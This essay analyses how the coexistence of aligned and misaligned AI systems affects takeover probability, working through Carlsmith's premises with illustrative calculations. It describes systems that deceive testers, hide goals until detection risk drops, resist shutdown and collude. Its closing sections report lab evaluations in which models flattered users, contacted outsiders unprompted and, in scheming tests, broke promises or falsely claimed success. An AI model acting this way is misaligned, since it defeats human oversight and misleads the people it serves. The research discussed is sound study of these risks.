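# Aligned and misaligned AI systems in the same world: what coexistence does to the probability of takeover

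## What does it mean for aligned and misaligned AI systems to coexist?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which nearly all humans permanently and unintentionally lose power to AI systems. Its likelihood depends largely on whether AI systems are aligned, meaning that they behave as their designers intend. Aligned and misaligned systems could be in use at the same time, because many companies and governments build AI in different ways, and each may run more than one system. Discussions often leave out this possibility and assume that people will either learn to build aligned systems or fail to. Aligned systems might help people stop the misaligned ones, or they might make very little difference, and estimates of takeover risk depend on which outcome one expects.

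Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report Joseph Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He divides the case for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability.

### Which systems the argument concerns

Carlsmith's argument concerns "advanced, planning, strategically aware" (APS) systems. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some task that brings real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people, such as what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop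 someone from switching it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game. A language model that can write an excellent business plan on request is not necessarily engaged in agentic planning, since it may not be choosing its words to achieve an objective.

An APS system need not match humans at everything, and several simpler programs working together can count as one. Carlsmith deliberately sets the threshold low and accepts that some systems above it would pose little threat. In 2021 he thought that the AI systems of the day lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. By February 2025, when he wrote *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, he thought that existing AI agents already met many of the conditions of agency and motivation that dangerous power-seeking requires.

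### What "aligned" means

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that comes from a fault in the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned. He illustrates the difference with an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company.

Only some misaligned behaviour is relevant to takeover. Suppose a program runs the electrical grid for two towns, and its faulty objectives lead it to supply only one of them in certain storms. The harm may be serious, but the program is not seeking power. It would be if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to remove it from control of the grid. Harm from power-seeking is much harder to contain, because the program works against the people trying to stop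 it.

Carlsmith distinguishes two standards for how reliably a system must avoid seeking power to count as aligned. A system meets the full standard if it would not seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input. It meets the practical standard if it would not do so on any input it will in fact receive. From here on, "aligned" has the practical sense, and a misaligned system is one that would seek power in unintended ways on some input it receives.

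The practical standard is the one that matters for what happens in the world. It is also easier to reach, because developers can restrict what a system is able to do and which situations it gets into. But whether a system meets this standard depends on its surroundings as well as on the system itself, so the same system can meet it in one setting and fail it in another, just as a guest who would steal only from an unlocked safe is, for practical purposes, honest in a house that has no safe.

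An aligned system is not necessarily a good one, since its designers may have bad intentions. For example, a system that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned. The term "unintended" is also imprecise. A developer might think it quite likely that a system will seek power and release it anyway. Carlsmith still counts that case as unintended, though he admits that the choice is not especially principled.

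### Good behaviour is weak evidence

A system that behaves well in every test may still be misaligned. The tests may have omitted the input that would trigger misaligned behavior, and wider use then brings opportunities that the tests did not simulate. Or the system may recognize that it is being tested and behave well because release would serve its objectives. Such a system is already misaligned during testing, since Carlsmith lists misleading people about one's goals among the ways of seeking power.

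A misaligned system with long-term objectives may go on doing its job for years after release because an open bid for power is not yet worth the risk of detection. In Carlsmith's example of what might change this, other misaligned systems disrupt society so badly that the balance of risk and reward shifts, and a system that had caused no trouble joins in. If the disruption never comes and the system deceives no one in the meantime, the same system with the same objectives counts as aligned, although an observer watching its ordinary work could not tell the two cases apart.

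### Where systems can differ

Models from different developers can differ in alignment, as can models from the same developer and copies of a single model. These possibilities follow from the definitions, but how large the differences are in practice is an empirical question.

Once a few developers can build APS systems, Carlsmith expects more and more others to follow, with substantially different beliefs, values and incentives unless they coordinate. For example, one may be overconfident in its tests, while another may work in a country where no regulator or court would hold it to account. It is less clear how much these differences will affect whether their systems are aligned. If alignment turns out to be easy, even careless developers will achieve it. The correlation of alignment is the degree to which different developers' systems turn out aligned or misaligned together. The higher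 it is, the less likely aligned and misaligned systems are to coexist.

One developer's models can also differ in alignment, so aligned and misaligned systems could coexist inside a single company. A new model usually has capabilities that the last one lacked, and a new capability can make an old incentive matter. Someone who learns how to break into bank accounts, for example, becomes more likely to consider plans that involve doing so. The older model may be aligned only because it can't do very much. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith points out that the project that builds the first superintelligent AI (one vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task) will also have earlier, weaker generations of AI, which may help to oversee and test the new system.

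Copies of one model start with the same objectives but receive different inputs. One copy may only ever sort invoices, while another, which manages computing for an army at war, may seize resources when it gets a chance that its makers never tested for. On the practical definition, the first copy is aligned and the second is not. If copies also learn as they work, they can diverge further. But the invoice-sorter would presumably also seize resources in the other copy's position, so relying on it for help against that copy would be a considerable risk.

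### Reckless developers and misaligned systems

Both reckless and careful developers can produce either aligned or misaligned systems. A developer is reckless if it deploys systems at a risk of misalignment that more careful developers would not accept. Whether the decision to deploy is reckless depends on what the developer knew or could have found out, whereas misalignment is a property of the system itself.

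| | The system turns out aligned | The system turns out misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | The precautions worked, or the problem was easy | The tests missed something, or the system deceived the testers |
| Reckless developer | The developer was lucky | The gamble failed |

Some invented figures illustrate how often a reckless developer might build an aligned system, or a careful one a misaligned system. Suppose careful developers accept at most a 2% risk of misalignment per release, and a reckless one accepts 30%. The reckless developer still builds an aligned system 70% of the time. Of the careful developers' releases at the 2% limit, one in fifty is misaligned, and many careful developers will together make a fair number of releases, so a few could be misaligned.

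Developers are tempted to be reckless partly because of the alignment tax, which is the money, time or capability they give up to make a system aligned instead of deploying a riskier one. For example, a developer might spend six more months on safety while a rival goes to market. If the tax is close to zero, even a developer that cares little about safety has little reason to avoid it. If it is high, cautious actors fall behind unless there is strong coordination, and Carlsmith notes that this includes people who want to use aligned systems to defend against misaligned ones. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that the tax only has to be low enough, given the competition developers actually face, to avoid a catastrophic loss of control.

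### Three worlds

The APS systems in use at a given time may all be aligned, all be misaligned, or include some of each, which makes a mixed world. Mixed worlds range from one misaligned system among thousands of aligned ones to the reverse. The number of systems of each kind is a poor guide to their influence, because a single system that controls data centres and factories can have more influence than a great many that answer customers' letters. And because good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment, people may not know which of these worlds they live in.

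Whether a world contains both aligned and misaligned AI systems is a separate question from how power is distributed in it. A unipolar world has one dominant actor, and a multipolar world has several of comparable power. All the AI systems in a multipolar world could be misaligned, and a unipolar world could have both kinds if the dominant actor is a company or state whose own systems differ. In the most extreme unipolar case, one actor has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI agent would have such an advantage if AI capabilities rose extremely fast, but he does not think it obvious, because many somewhat weaker AI systems would already be at work in the same project and in rival projects.

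### Takeover by one system or by many

A takeover could involve many misaligned systems of similar ability, with no single winner. These systems might compete with one another, cooperate when it suited them, and ignore humans. Carlsmith compares humans in this scenario to chimpanzees today, which remain disempowered relative to humans even though no single human or institution rules the world and humans constantly quarrel among themselves.

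In 2025 Carlsmith said that he liked the word "takeover" less than "loss of control" because it suggests one coordinated effort. He has in mind a messier case, in which AI systems with different motives escape human control separately. They fight and trade with each other, with humans and with better-behaved AI systems, and still end up with all the power. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, uses "takeover" as shorthand for total human disempowerment. That definition covers both cases, but not the one in which people knowingly and freely hand power to AI systems, although such a handover can make a later seizure easier.

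The chimpanzee comparison fits a world where every AI system is misaligned better than a mixed one, where some of the powerful systems behave as people intended. Chimpanzees never designed any humans to do what they wanted. This is roughly why Christiano thinks that, where AI is very widely used, one badly behaved system is generally not a problem, since other systems would oppose it or flag it for humans to correct. He worries more that many systems might fail at the same time. The other systems would have to be willing to help, and they would not be if they colluded, meaning they cooperated with one another against the people they are supposed to serve. They would also have to be strong enough. Christiano has named a related claim the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that humans with the same resources as a misaligned AI can match any strategy it could use to gain influence.

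### Conditional probabilities

To put numbers on any of this one needs conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Say, purely for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that some deployed APS system is misaligned, and that if one is, there is a 20% chance of takeover. The chance that both happen is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%. In symbols,

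P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where the upright bar reads "given". A structured argument extends the same step to a longer chain. Each premise gets a probability on the supposition that all the earlier premises hold, and the product is the probability that every one of them is true.

Carlsmith uses this method and lists several ways it can mislead. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to push the product down. The conclusion may also come true even if some premise is false, so the product is a lower bound. And it is hard to fully imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true. Coexistence makes this last difficulty worse, because supposing that some system is misaligned leaves open whether the others are. Most people would think takeover more likely if all the systems were misaligned than if only some were. The 20% in the example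 is therefore an average over these two cases, weighted by how likely each is.

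## Where does coexistence enter the argument for takeover?

Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe has six premises about what will happen by 2070. The table gives his 2021 credences (subjective probabilities), each conditional on the premises above it, and their running product. The short names for the premises come from the philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

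| Premise | Claim | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People become able to build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
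| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all the premises gives about 5%. Takeover itself needs only the first five premises, which give 5.4%, because the catastrophe premise is about whether takeover would destroy most of the value of humanity's future. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, but his note on the change has no new probabilities for the separate premises, so the calculations here use the old ones.

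The coexistence of aligned and misaligned systems matters to the three middle premises in the list. Carlsmith gives the alignment difficulty premise only a 40% probability because he is unsure how hard it will be to build a system that stays aligned on the inputs it receives in use. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should catch many faults before release. A misaligned system would still look attractive to deploy only if it deceived its testers, or if its developers misjudged it or knowingly took the risk.

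If people do face that temptation, Carlsmith thinks serious harm is more likely than not, so he gives power-seeking a 65% chance. The other 35% covers the possibility that early failures alert people in time, that the systems are too limited to do so much damage, or that developers avoid such expensive mistakes. The damage in question is a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That is still far less than the loss of all human power, so he gives disempowerment a 40% chance if it happens, though he thinks that by then "things are looking dire".

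### The 2025 wording

A version less than half as long appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith quotes this version's conclusion, which again puts the risk above 10%. The shorter version also assumes that developers will differ, since he expects strong incentives to build powerful AI agents "among many actors, of widely varying levels of social responsibility".

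The premises as Thorstad reproduces them are worded more compactly, and match the summary in the abstract of the 2021 report. The power-seeking premise still concerns "some" misaligned systems but omits the trillion-dollar threshold. The disempowerment premise now reads "This problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity", without the words "in aggregate". The logic is the same, since "this problem" is still the behaviour of several systems, but a reader who sees only the short form could easily picture a single machine. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) similarly restates the premise as the claim that misaligned power-seeking will lead to permanent human disempowerment. The fuller 2021 wording is a better guide to what would change in a world with both aligned and misaligned systems.

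### What one aligned system can refute

The alignment-difficulty premise is about how hard one engineering task is relative to another. It is much harder to build a house that will survive a strong earthquake than one that merely looks solid, yet many cities contain both kinds. Likewise, a world could hold thousands of aligned AI systems that had all taken great effort to align. Their existence would show that people can build aligned systems, but not how much harder that was than building misaligned ones.

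The power-seeking premise needs only *some* misaligned systems. Write D for "deployed" and M for "misaligned". The premise then implies

∃x (Dx and Mx),

which reads "there is at least one system that is both deployed and misaligned". That is perfectly compatible with there also being a deployed system that is aligned. To contradict it, one would have to establish that every deployed system is aligned, and neither one aligned system nor a million can establish that. Aligned systems could still make the premise false in a different way, by keeping the total damage below the threshold. They might catch misaligned systems early, or deter them from trying.

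The disempowerment premise requires misaligned systems to disempower humans "in aggregate" and "permanently". It can be true even if no single system takes over and most attempts to gain power fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that people and their aligned systems stop nine attempts in ten. If misaligned systems make ten small attempts a year, one succeeds and does minor harm. If they make ten thousand, a thousand succeed, and humans have to regain power faster than they lose it. As long as humans do, the premise is false, however much trouble the misaligned systems cause.

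Coexistence enters the argument mainly at the question of whether a bid for power would succeed. Carlsmith points out that this depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the ability of the system making the bid. He expects future defences to be much better than those of 2021, partly because people will have AI systems that behave as intended, at least in some settings. Coexistence could also indirectly make alignment less difficult, because people might use systems they can already trust to find better ways of aligning the next ones. Both effects depend on what aligned systems do, so their existence alone doesn't refute any of the premises.

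### Two bad inferences

For the existence of misaligned systems to lead to takeover, one of them must meet a situation in which it seeks power, seek a great deal of it, and succeed. Thorstad doubts that AI systems would seek that much power. Most people pursue money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity. He uses "misaligned" broadly enough to include a system that values green tea slightly too much. His objection is therefore weaker against systems defined as ones that would seek power on some input, though even these might want only some extra computing time.

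Success is also far from assured. A system seeking power on a large scale would probably need some combination of computing power, money, automated factories and people willing to work for it, and it would often need secrecy too. Carlsmith notes that manufacturing and scientific work can require large, conspicuous facilities, which conflicts with the need for secrecy. A system that outperforms the best individual humans may still lose to a large organisation with good technology, including aligned AI. He finds it plausible that people would contain a series of increasingly serious failures, and that the worst of these would lead to product recalls, new laws or bans. Nuclear accidents, for example, helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States.

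His own credences leave plenty of room for this. If aligned systems are much harder to build, the chance of takeover by his route is 0.65 × 0.40 = 26%, so he expects people to avoid that kind of takeover in roughly three-quarters of such worlds.

The opposite inference, that we are safe because some systems are aligned, is no better. Carlsmith compares misaligned APS systems to an engineered virus, because both may become harder to stop the further they spread. If one laboratory lets a deadly virus escape, people are in danger even if a hundred others kept theirs contained. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, since a secure laboratory does nothing about a virus that has already escaped elsewhere, while an aligned system could search for copies of the misaligned one, repair the computers it attacks and warn the people it is deceiving.

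Still, most aligned systems would not be policing other AI systems. A program for booking hospital appointments, for example, is unlikely to be designed for that. For coexistence to protect anyone, some aligned systems must have that job, enough computing power and access to do it, and operators who let them act in time. These conditions could hold in some mixed worlds and fail in others, so a mix of aligned and misaligned systems guarantees neither safety nor disaster.

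### Counting aligned systems twice

If aligned systems can help, it is reasonable to lower the credence for disempowerment somewhat, but it is easy to count the same good news twice. The 40% credence applies only to worlds where alignment is much harder and misaligned systems have already done enormous damage, and relatively few of those worlds have many aligned systems.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Take 1,000 possible worlds in which APS systems are affordable and people have strong incentives to build them. Using Carlsmith's credences, alignment is much harder in 400 of these worlds, and misaligned systems do over a trillion dollars of damage in 260 of those 400. Suppose that 620 of the 1,000 are "aligned-rich", meaning that aligned systems control most of the computing power available to AI. Alignment will not have been much harder in most of these 620 worlds. Suppose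 it was much harder in 80 of them, and that only 20 of those 80 suffer the trillion-dollar damage.

| Worlds remaining | Total | Aligned-rich | Aligned-rich share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are affordable and incentives are strong | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |
| Alignment is also much harder | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Misaligned systems also do over $1 trillion of damage | 260 | 20 | 8% |

Suppose also that, once the damage has occurred, the chance of takeover is 10% in an aligned-rich world and 42.5% in any other. Takeover then happens in 2 of the 20 aligned-rich worlds and 102 of the other 240, or 104 of all 260. The right credence for disempowerment is therefore 40%, the same as Carlsmith's.

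Somebody who fell into the trap would reason that aligned systems are dominant in 62% of worlds and use that share to weight the two cases:

0.62 × 0.10 + 0.38 × 0.425 ≈ 0.22.

The credence for disempowerment falls from 40% to 22%, and the estimate for existential catastrophe falls from 5.1% to 2.9%, even though this person has learned nothing new about aligned systems. The alignment-difficulty and power-seeking premises had already excluded 600 of the 620 worlds with many aligned systems, but the calculation lowers the credence for disempowerment as if those worlds were still included.

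Deterrence can lead to the same mistake. If misaligned systems hold back because they expect aligned ones to catch them, we should lower our credence in power-seeking. But if misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, deterrence has failed, at least for them, so it would be wrong to apply the full discount again to disempowerment. The damage is also evidence that the defenders are weaker than we had hoped.

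An estimate of the probability of disempowerment should still account for aligned systems. Some careful developers may have aligned their systems even though it was much harder, and those systems may be strong enough to change the outcome. The estimate should reflect how much aligned systems would help in a world that had already gone this badly. Thorstad lists the premises without their conditions, which is fine in his paper because he wants to dispute particular claims. But a reader who assigned probabilities to that version and multiplied them could easily answer the wrong question.

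### The branch that the product leaves out

Carlsmith's estimate also errs in the other direction. He gives a 60% chance that alignment is *not* much harder, and those worlds add nothing to the product of his probabilities, even though some of them may not be safe.

The premise might be false because alignment turns out to be easy, or because misaligned systems misbehave so openly that nobody wants them. It might also be false because aligned systems are only somewhat harder to build, requiring perhaps an extra month of testing and 5% more computing power. Most developers would accept that, but a few might refuse because they are in a hurry, do not believe in the danger or are fighting a war. They could then deploy misaligned systems in a world where nearly everyone else's were aligned. Such a mixed world is fairly ordinary, but the six premises do not cover it.

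To include it, write T for takeover and H for the claim that alignment is much harder. Among worlds where APS systems are affordable and incentives are strong,

P(T) = P(H) × P(T | H) + P(not H) × P(T | not H).

Carlsmith's credences supply only the part of the sum in which alignment is much harder, which is 0.40 × 0.26 = 0.104. For the other part we need a probability of takeover in worlds where alignment is not much harder. This should be well below 26%, because fewer developers would deploy misaligned systems and more aligned ones would stand in their way. Suppose there is a 25% chance that reckless developers' systems do very serious damage and, if they do, a 20% chance that their power-seeking grows into takeover. That makes 5%. Multiplying by the credences for possibility, incentives and catastrophe as well gives

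0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 percentage points. The estimate rises from 5.1% to 6.6%.

The 5% is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Chance of takeover if alignment is not much harder | Points added | New total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 5.4% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 6.6% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 8.1% |
| 17% | 5.0 | 10.2% |

If the probability of takeover in the omitted branch is about 17%, that branch adds as much risk as the entire original argument. That probability seems high to me for worlds where aligned systems are fairly easy to build, but someone who thinks one determined misaligned system could overwhelm all its opponents might well go higher. Someone who trusts a well-equipped aligned majority would choose 1% or less. Both can agree on how hard alignment is, so they disagree almost entirely about coexistence.

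The omission matters most to people who are optimistic about alignment, because the omitted branch is a sizable part of their remaining risk. If the credence that alignment is difficult were 80% instead of 40%, the original product would double to 10.3%. The omitted branch would shrink to 0.5 points, assuming the chance of takeover within it stayed at 5%, so leaving it out would have little effect on the total.

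Carlsmith allows for omissions of this kind. The product is only a lower bound, so he would add "a percentage point or two" for takeover scenarios that do not fit every premise, though he admits that this adjustment is especially unprincipled. His examples include systems that escape before anyone decides to deploy them, systems that people build out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives, and power-seeking by systems that fall short of the APS definition. He does not mention reckless developers in a world where alignment is only a little harder. On the illustrative figures, that possibility alone would account for most of the percentage point or two he adds.

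Carlsmith also restates his premises as six ways things could turn out fine, and gets a 95% chance of avoiding "scenarios like the one discussed in the report". Worlds where aligned systems are not much harder to build than misaligned ones account for 31 of those 95 percentage points. His wording is accurate, because those worlds do avoid the scenario he describes. But anyone who quotes the 95% as the chance of avoiding takeover assumes that those worlds carry no risk of takeover.

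### Treating AI as one decision-maker

Some arguments leave out worlds that contain both aligned and misaligned AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares possible futures after the arrival of transformative AI, defined as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. In the best of these futures, an AI runs a fully automated economy for the good of humanity. In the bad ones, the AI is misaligned, and humans may die out immediately or later. Growiec and Prettner find that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small danger.

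Assuming a single AI is a convenient simplification, but it reduces three of Carlsmith's premises to the question of whether that AI is aligned. It also leaves out the opposition that a misaligned system would meet from aligned ones. Growiec and Prettner also define "takeover" more broadly than Carlsmith, including cases where people voluntarily hand over decisions, so even their best future contains a takeover of sorts. Their probabilities and his are not directly comparable.

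They do give a reason for expecting one AI to win. Unlike a human brain, a program can be copied as many times as there is hardware to run it. If several transformative AIs appeared at about the same time, the more intelligent ones would probably improve themselves faster and acquire more computing power, and one might eventually dominate. They add that a lasting balance between several competing AIs would also be bad for humans.

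I doubt that easy copying leads to a single winner, because rivals can copy their programs too, and copying software does not give anyone another company's data centres. The argument works only if small differences in ability compound faster than the others can catch up, and Growiec and Prettner claim only that this may happen. If it does, coexistence is temporary, although what happens during it could decide whether the winner is aligned. If it does not, and some of the competing systems are aligned and the people they serve hold some of the power, the claim that a lasting balance would be bad for humans needs separate support.

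### Is it survival that needs many things to go right?

Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report, the alignment researcher Nate Soares and the forecaster Eli Lifland, object to how it divides up the problem. The Alignment Newsletter also lists three main disagreements Soares has with the report's substance, including his belief that advanced AI will arrive much sooner, but his objection to its method bears more directly on coexistence.

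A list of six premises makes catastrophe look like the outcome that needs many things to happen. Soares thinks it may be more natural to see many separate routes to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough. On that view, survival needs many things to go right, since people have to block every route. The two descriptions can express the same probability, because "not both A and B" means the same as "either not A or not B". But people may give different probabilities depending on which description they read.

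Lifland thinks that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system, or group of systems, would disempower humanity. He thinks they should also ask how likely the world is to reach a state where *no* actor deploys a system that does so. If that state is hard to reach, the premises may deserve credences well above 90%, higher than most people are willing to assign. He compares the problem to a board game in which a good player looks for positions that are very likely to win. One such position would be a world where aligned APS systems were so well established that misaligned ones had almost no chance of appearing and ruining it. A less ambitious one might combine a slowdown by the major developers with weaker AI systems that watch for dangerous new ones.

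A small annual risk of takeover can add up to a much larger one over decades. If the chance were 1% a year, the chance of a takeover within thirty years would be 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Someone who considered only one year's systems at a time might find each risk tolerable and overlook the total.

Carlsmith replied to Lifland that estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people will misuse aligned systems or suffer some unrelated disaster. But he agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and that his report might have made this clearer. In the report, he argues that a bias in one method does not make the alternatives better. Some outcomes do depend on many conditions, and compressing those conditions into one or two premises can hide this.

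He also tried a shorter version with only three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. As he recognises, this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. Varying his credences is more informative. When he put low-end and high-end figures into the six premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. Both ranges are much wider than the 1.5 points from the omitted branch.

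I think Soares and Lifland are right that we should estimate the chance of lasting safety as well as the chance of catastrophe, and mixed worlds are a good reason to do so. Aligned systems might make it permanently difficult for anyone to release a misaligned one, and then the yearly risks would soon stop accumulating. Or they might defeat only the misaligned systems that exist at the time, and people would have to rely on them to win again whenever a developer released another.

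## Would different developers' systems be aligned or misaligned together?

Aligned systems can protect people from misaligned ones only if some developers succeed at alignment while others fail. How often that happens depends on how strongly success at alignment is correlated between developers. If the correlation is high, the systems will usually all be aligned or all be misaligned, so the question of whether good systems can stop bad ones will rarely arise. If it is low and there are more than a few developers, the world will very likely contain both kinds.

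### Reasons to expect the same outcome everywhere

All developers face much the same technical problem. Even careless developers will succeed if alignment is easy, and careful ones will probably fail if nobody knows how to do it. Carlsmith mentions this source of correlation, which would exist even if developers never spoke to each other.

The cost of building advanced AI also makes it more likely that systems will be aligned or misaligned together. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has trained one can run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to pay for access to an existing model than to train their own. A bank, a hospital and a law firm might therefore use three products with different names that all run on the same model, and if that model has dangerous objectives, all three products could have them.

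Some organisations will still train their own models. A government, for example, may not want its army to depend on a foreign company. But a failed training run is very expensive, so the least risky choice is to copy a method that has already worked. Developers also read the same published research and train on much of the same internet text. Some use distillation, training one model to imitate another's outputs, which could carry a fault from one company's model into a rival's.

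The resemblance could also persist from one generation to the next, because developers use existing AI systems to help build new ones. An aligned system that is good at alignment research should tend to produce aligned successors. A misaligned one might pass on its faults or deliberately give bad advice.

A reckless latecomer's misaligned system may be too weak to pose much of a threat. Any given system gets cheaper to build over time, and more people become able to build it, but by then the leading developers will probably have much better systems. The systems that matter for takeover would then come from a few leaders with similar methods, and would tend to be aligned or misaligned together. Even without one dominant developer or a sudden leap in ability, many companies making slow progress side by side could build the same faults into their systems.

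If this is right, it matters a great deal whether the first advanced system is aligned, because later ones will resemble it. People may also get less warning of misalignment. A deceptive system might reveal itself by making a premature bid for power if it expects its developer to replace it with a system that has different goals. It has less reason to hurry if its replacement would share its goals.

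### Reasons to expect different outcomes

Developers who use similar methods can still produce systems that differ in alignment. They usually train a general model first and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on selected examples to shape its behaviour. Two developers may use almost the same algorithms to train the general model but very different examples to fine-tune it.

How much it matters that two systems share a general model depends on what fine-tuning does to a very capable model. Fine-tuning may do little more than direct the model to a particular job, in which case a bookkeeping program and a military planner built on the same model would also share its deeper objectives. Or it may change the objectives themselves, so that two companies could start with the same model and end up with one aligned system and one misaligned one. Someone could also fine-tune an aligned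 model into a misaligned one, deliberately or because they did not follow the instructions. People who disagree about how correlated alignment is across systems often disagree about what fine-tuning does.

Developers also differ in their goals, their resources and the restrictions they put on their systems. A company that makes a maths tutor has no use for a program that deceives people, but an army may want one that deceives only the enemy. A rich company can spend months watching how its model behaves in unusual situations, while a start-up that is about to run out of money may test its model for a week. One developer may keep its system aligned in the practical sense by confining it to narrow tasks, while another leaves its system unrestricted.

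Experience could also weaken the correlation. If the first advanced system fails, rival developers have a good reason to stop copying it, but only if the failure is visible and survivable. Even then, companies sometimes keep copying a product after its dangers are known.

Another reason to think shared failure is more likely than shared success is that some developers may not use a method of alignment even if one exists. If no method exists, even careful developers will lack one, so we should expect nearly every system to be misaligned. If a good method exists but takes money and time to use, some developers will not use it, so we should still expect some misaligned systems.

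### A model with five developers

Suppose five developers each have a 50% chance of building an aligned system. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five systems are aligned is 0.5^5, or about 3%. The chance that all five are misaligned is the same, which leaves a 94% chance of a mixed world.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a single toss settles the outcome for all five, perhaps because they copied the same method, and a 20% chance that each tosses its own coin. Any given developer still has a 50% chance of success. But a mixed world can arise only if the tosses are separate, so its probability is

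0.20 × 0.9375 ≈ 0.19.

The chance that all five are aligned is

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.03125 ≈ 0.41,

and the chance that all five are misaligned is also 41%.

To allow for the difference between shared ignorance and shared knowledge, suppose instead that there is a 62.5% chance that somebody finds a working method and makes it available to everyone. If that happens, each developer has an independent 80% chance of using it properly. Without the method, every system is misaligned. Each developer's overall chance of success is 0.625 × 0.80, which is again 50%, but all five now succeed only 20% of the time and all fail 38% of the time.

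| | Independent outcomes | 80% chance of one shared outcome | Shared method, uneven use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five aligned | 3% | 41% | 20% |
| Mixed world | 94% | 19% | 42% |
| All five misaligned | 3% | 41% | 38% |
| If one is known to be aligned, chance that the other four are | 6% | 81% | 41% |
| If one is known to be misaligned, chance that the other four are | 6% | 81% | 75% |

The last two rows give the chance that the other four match a particular developer whose result we have learned. To work out the 81%, divide the chance that all five are aligned by the chance that this one is:

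0.406 / 0.50 ≈ 0.81.

If outcomes are independent, one developer's success is no evidence about the others, and the chance that the other four systems are all aligned is still 6%. If the outcome is probably shared, the same success makes it much more likely that the others are aligned too. If alignment depends on a shared method that developers use unevenly, one success shows that the method exists but not that the other four will use it, so the chance that they are all aligned is only 41%. One failure in this case is more informative, because it may mean that no such method exists.

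These figures assume that we chose the developer before learning its result. Learning only that at least one of the five succeeded is weaker evidence. In that case, the chance that all five systems are aligned is about 3% if the outcomes are independent and 68% if the developers are likely to share the same outcome.

These numbers are invented, but they show how strong the correlation has to be before we can neglect mixed worlds. In the version with a possible shared toss, the chance of a shared outcome has to be about 90% to bring the chance of a mixed world below 10%. Copying and common difficulties might produce a correlation that strong, but it's hard to be confident that they will, because developers differ.

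### Putting different companies' models through the same tests

Nobody can yet measure how often different developers' superhuman systems turn out aligned together, but researchers can give today's models the same task and see whether they misbehave in the same way. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, after relaxing some of the models' usual filters.

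*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which compared four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude played the user and made up the setting, such as a company's files and messages. The researchers pooled about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with 250 of 80 turns and had Claude Opus 4 score them. In nearly all cases, it scored them without any sign of which model had taken part.

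Models from both companies shared several faults. They flattered users, and in extreme cases all six encouraged people who seemed to be suffering from delusions. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, one model from each company, did this especially often. All six also occasionally reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 was running a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists about the hotels that were getting most of the water.

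On other measures the models differed widely, often more within a company than between the two companies. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks and make drugs, usually after a simple request. Claude Opus 4 resisted more, and Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious still. On this measure, OpenAI's o3 was closer to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 than to OpenAI's own GPT-4o.

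OpenAI (2025) tested for scheming, which here covers lying, deliberately underperforming and pursuing a goal at the user's expense. It built 13 multi-step scenarios with Apollo Research and ran each 100 times. In one, an agent promises a supervisor not to use a powerful tool and later finds that the tool would get a much better result. In another, the agent gets an impossible programming task and may claim success. The testers checked whether the agent misbehaved and whether it lied about it afterwards.

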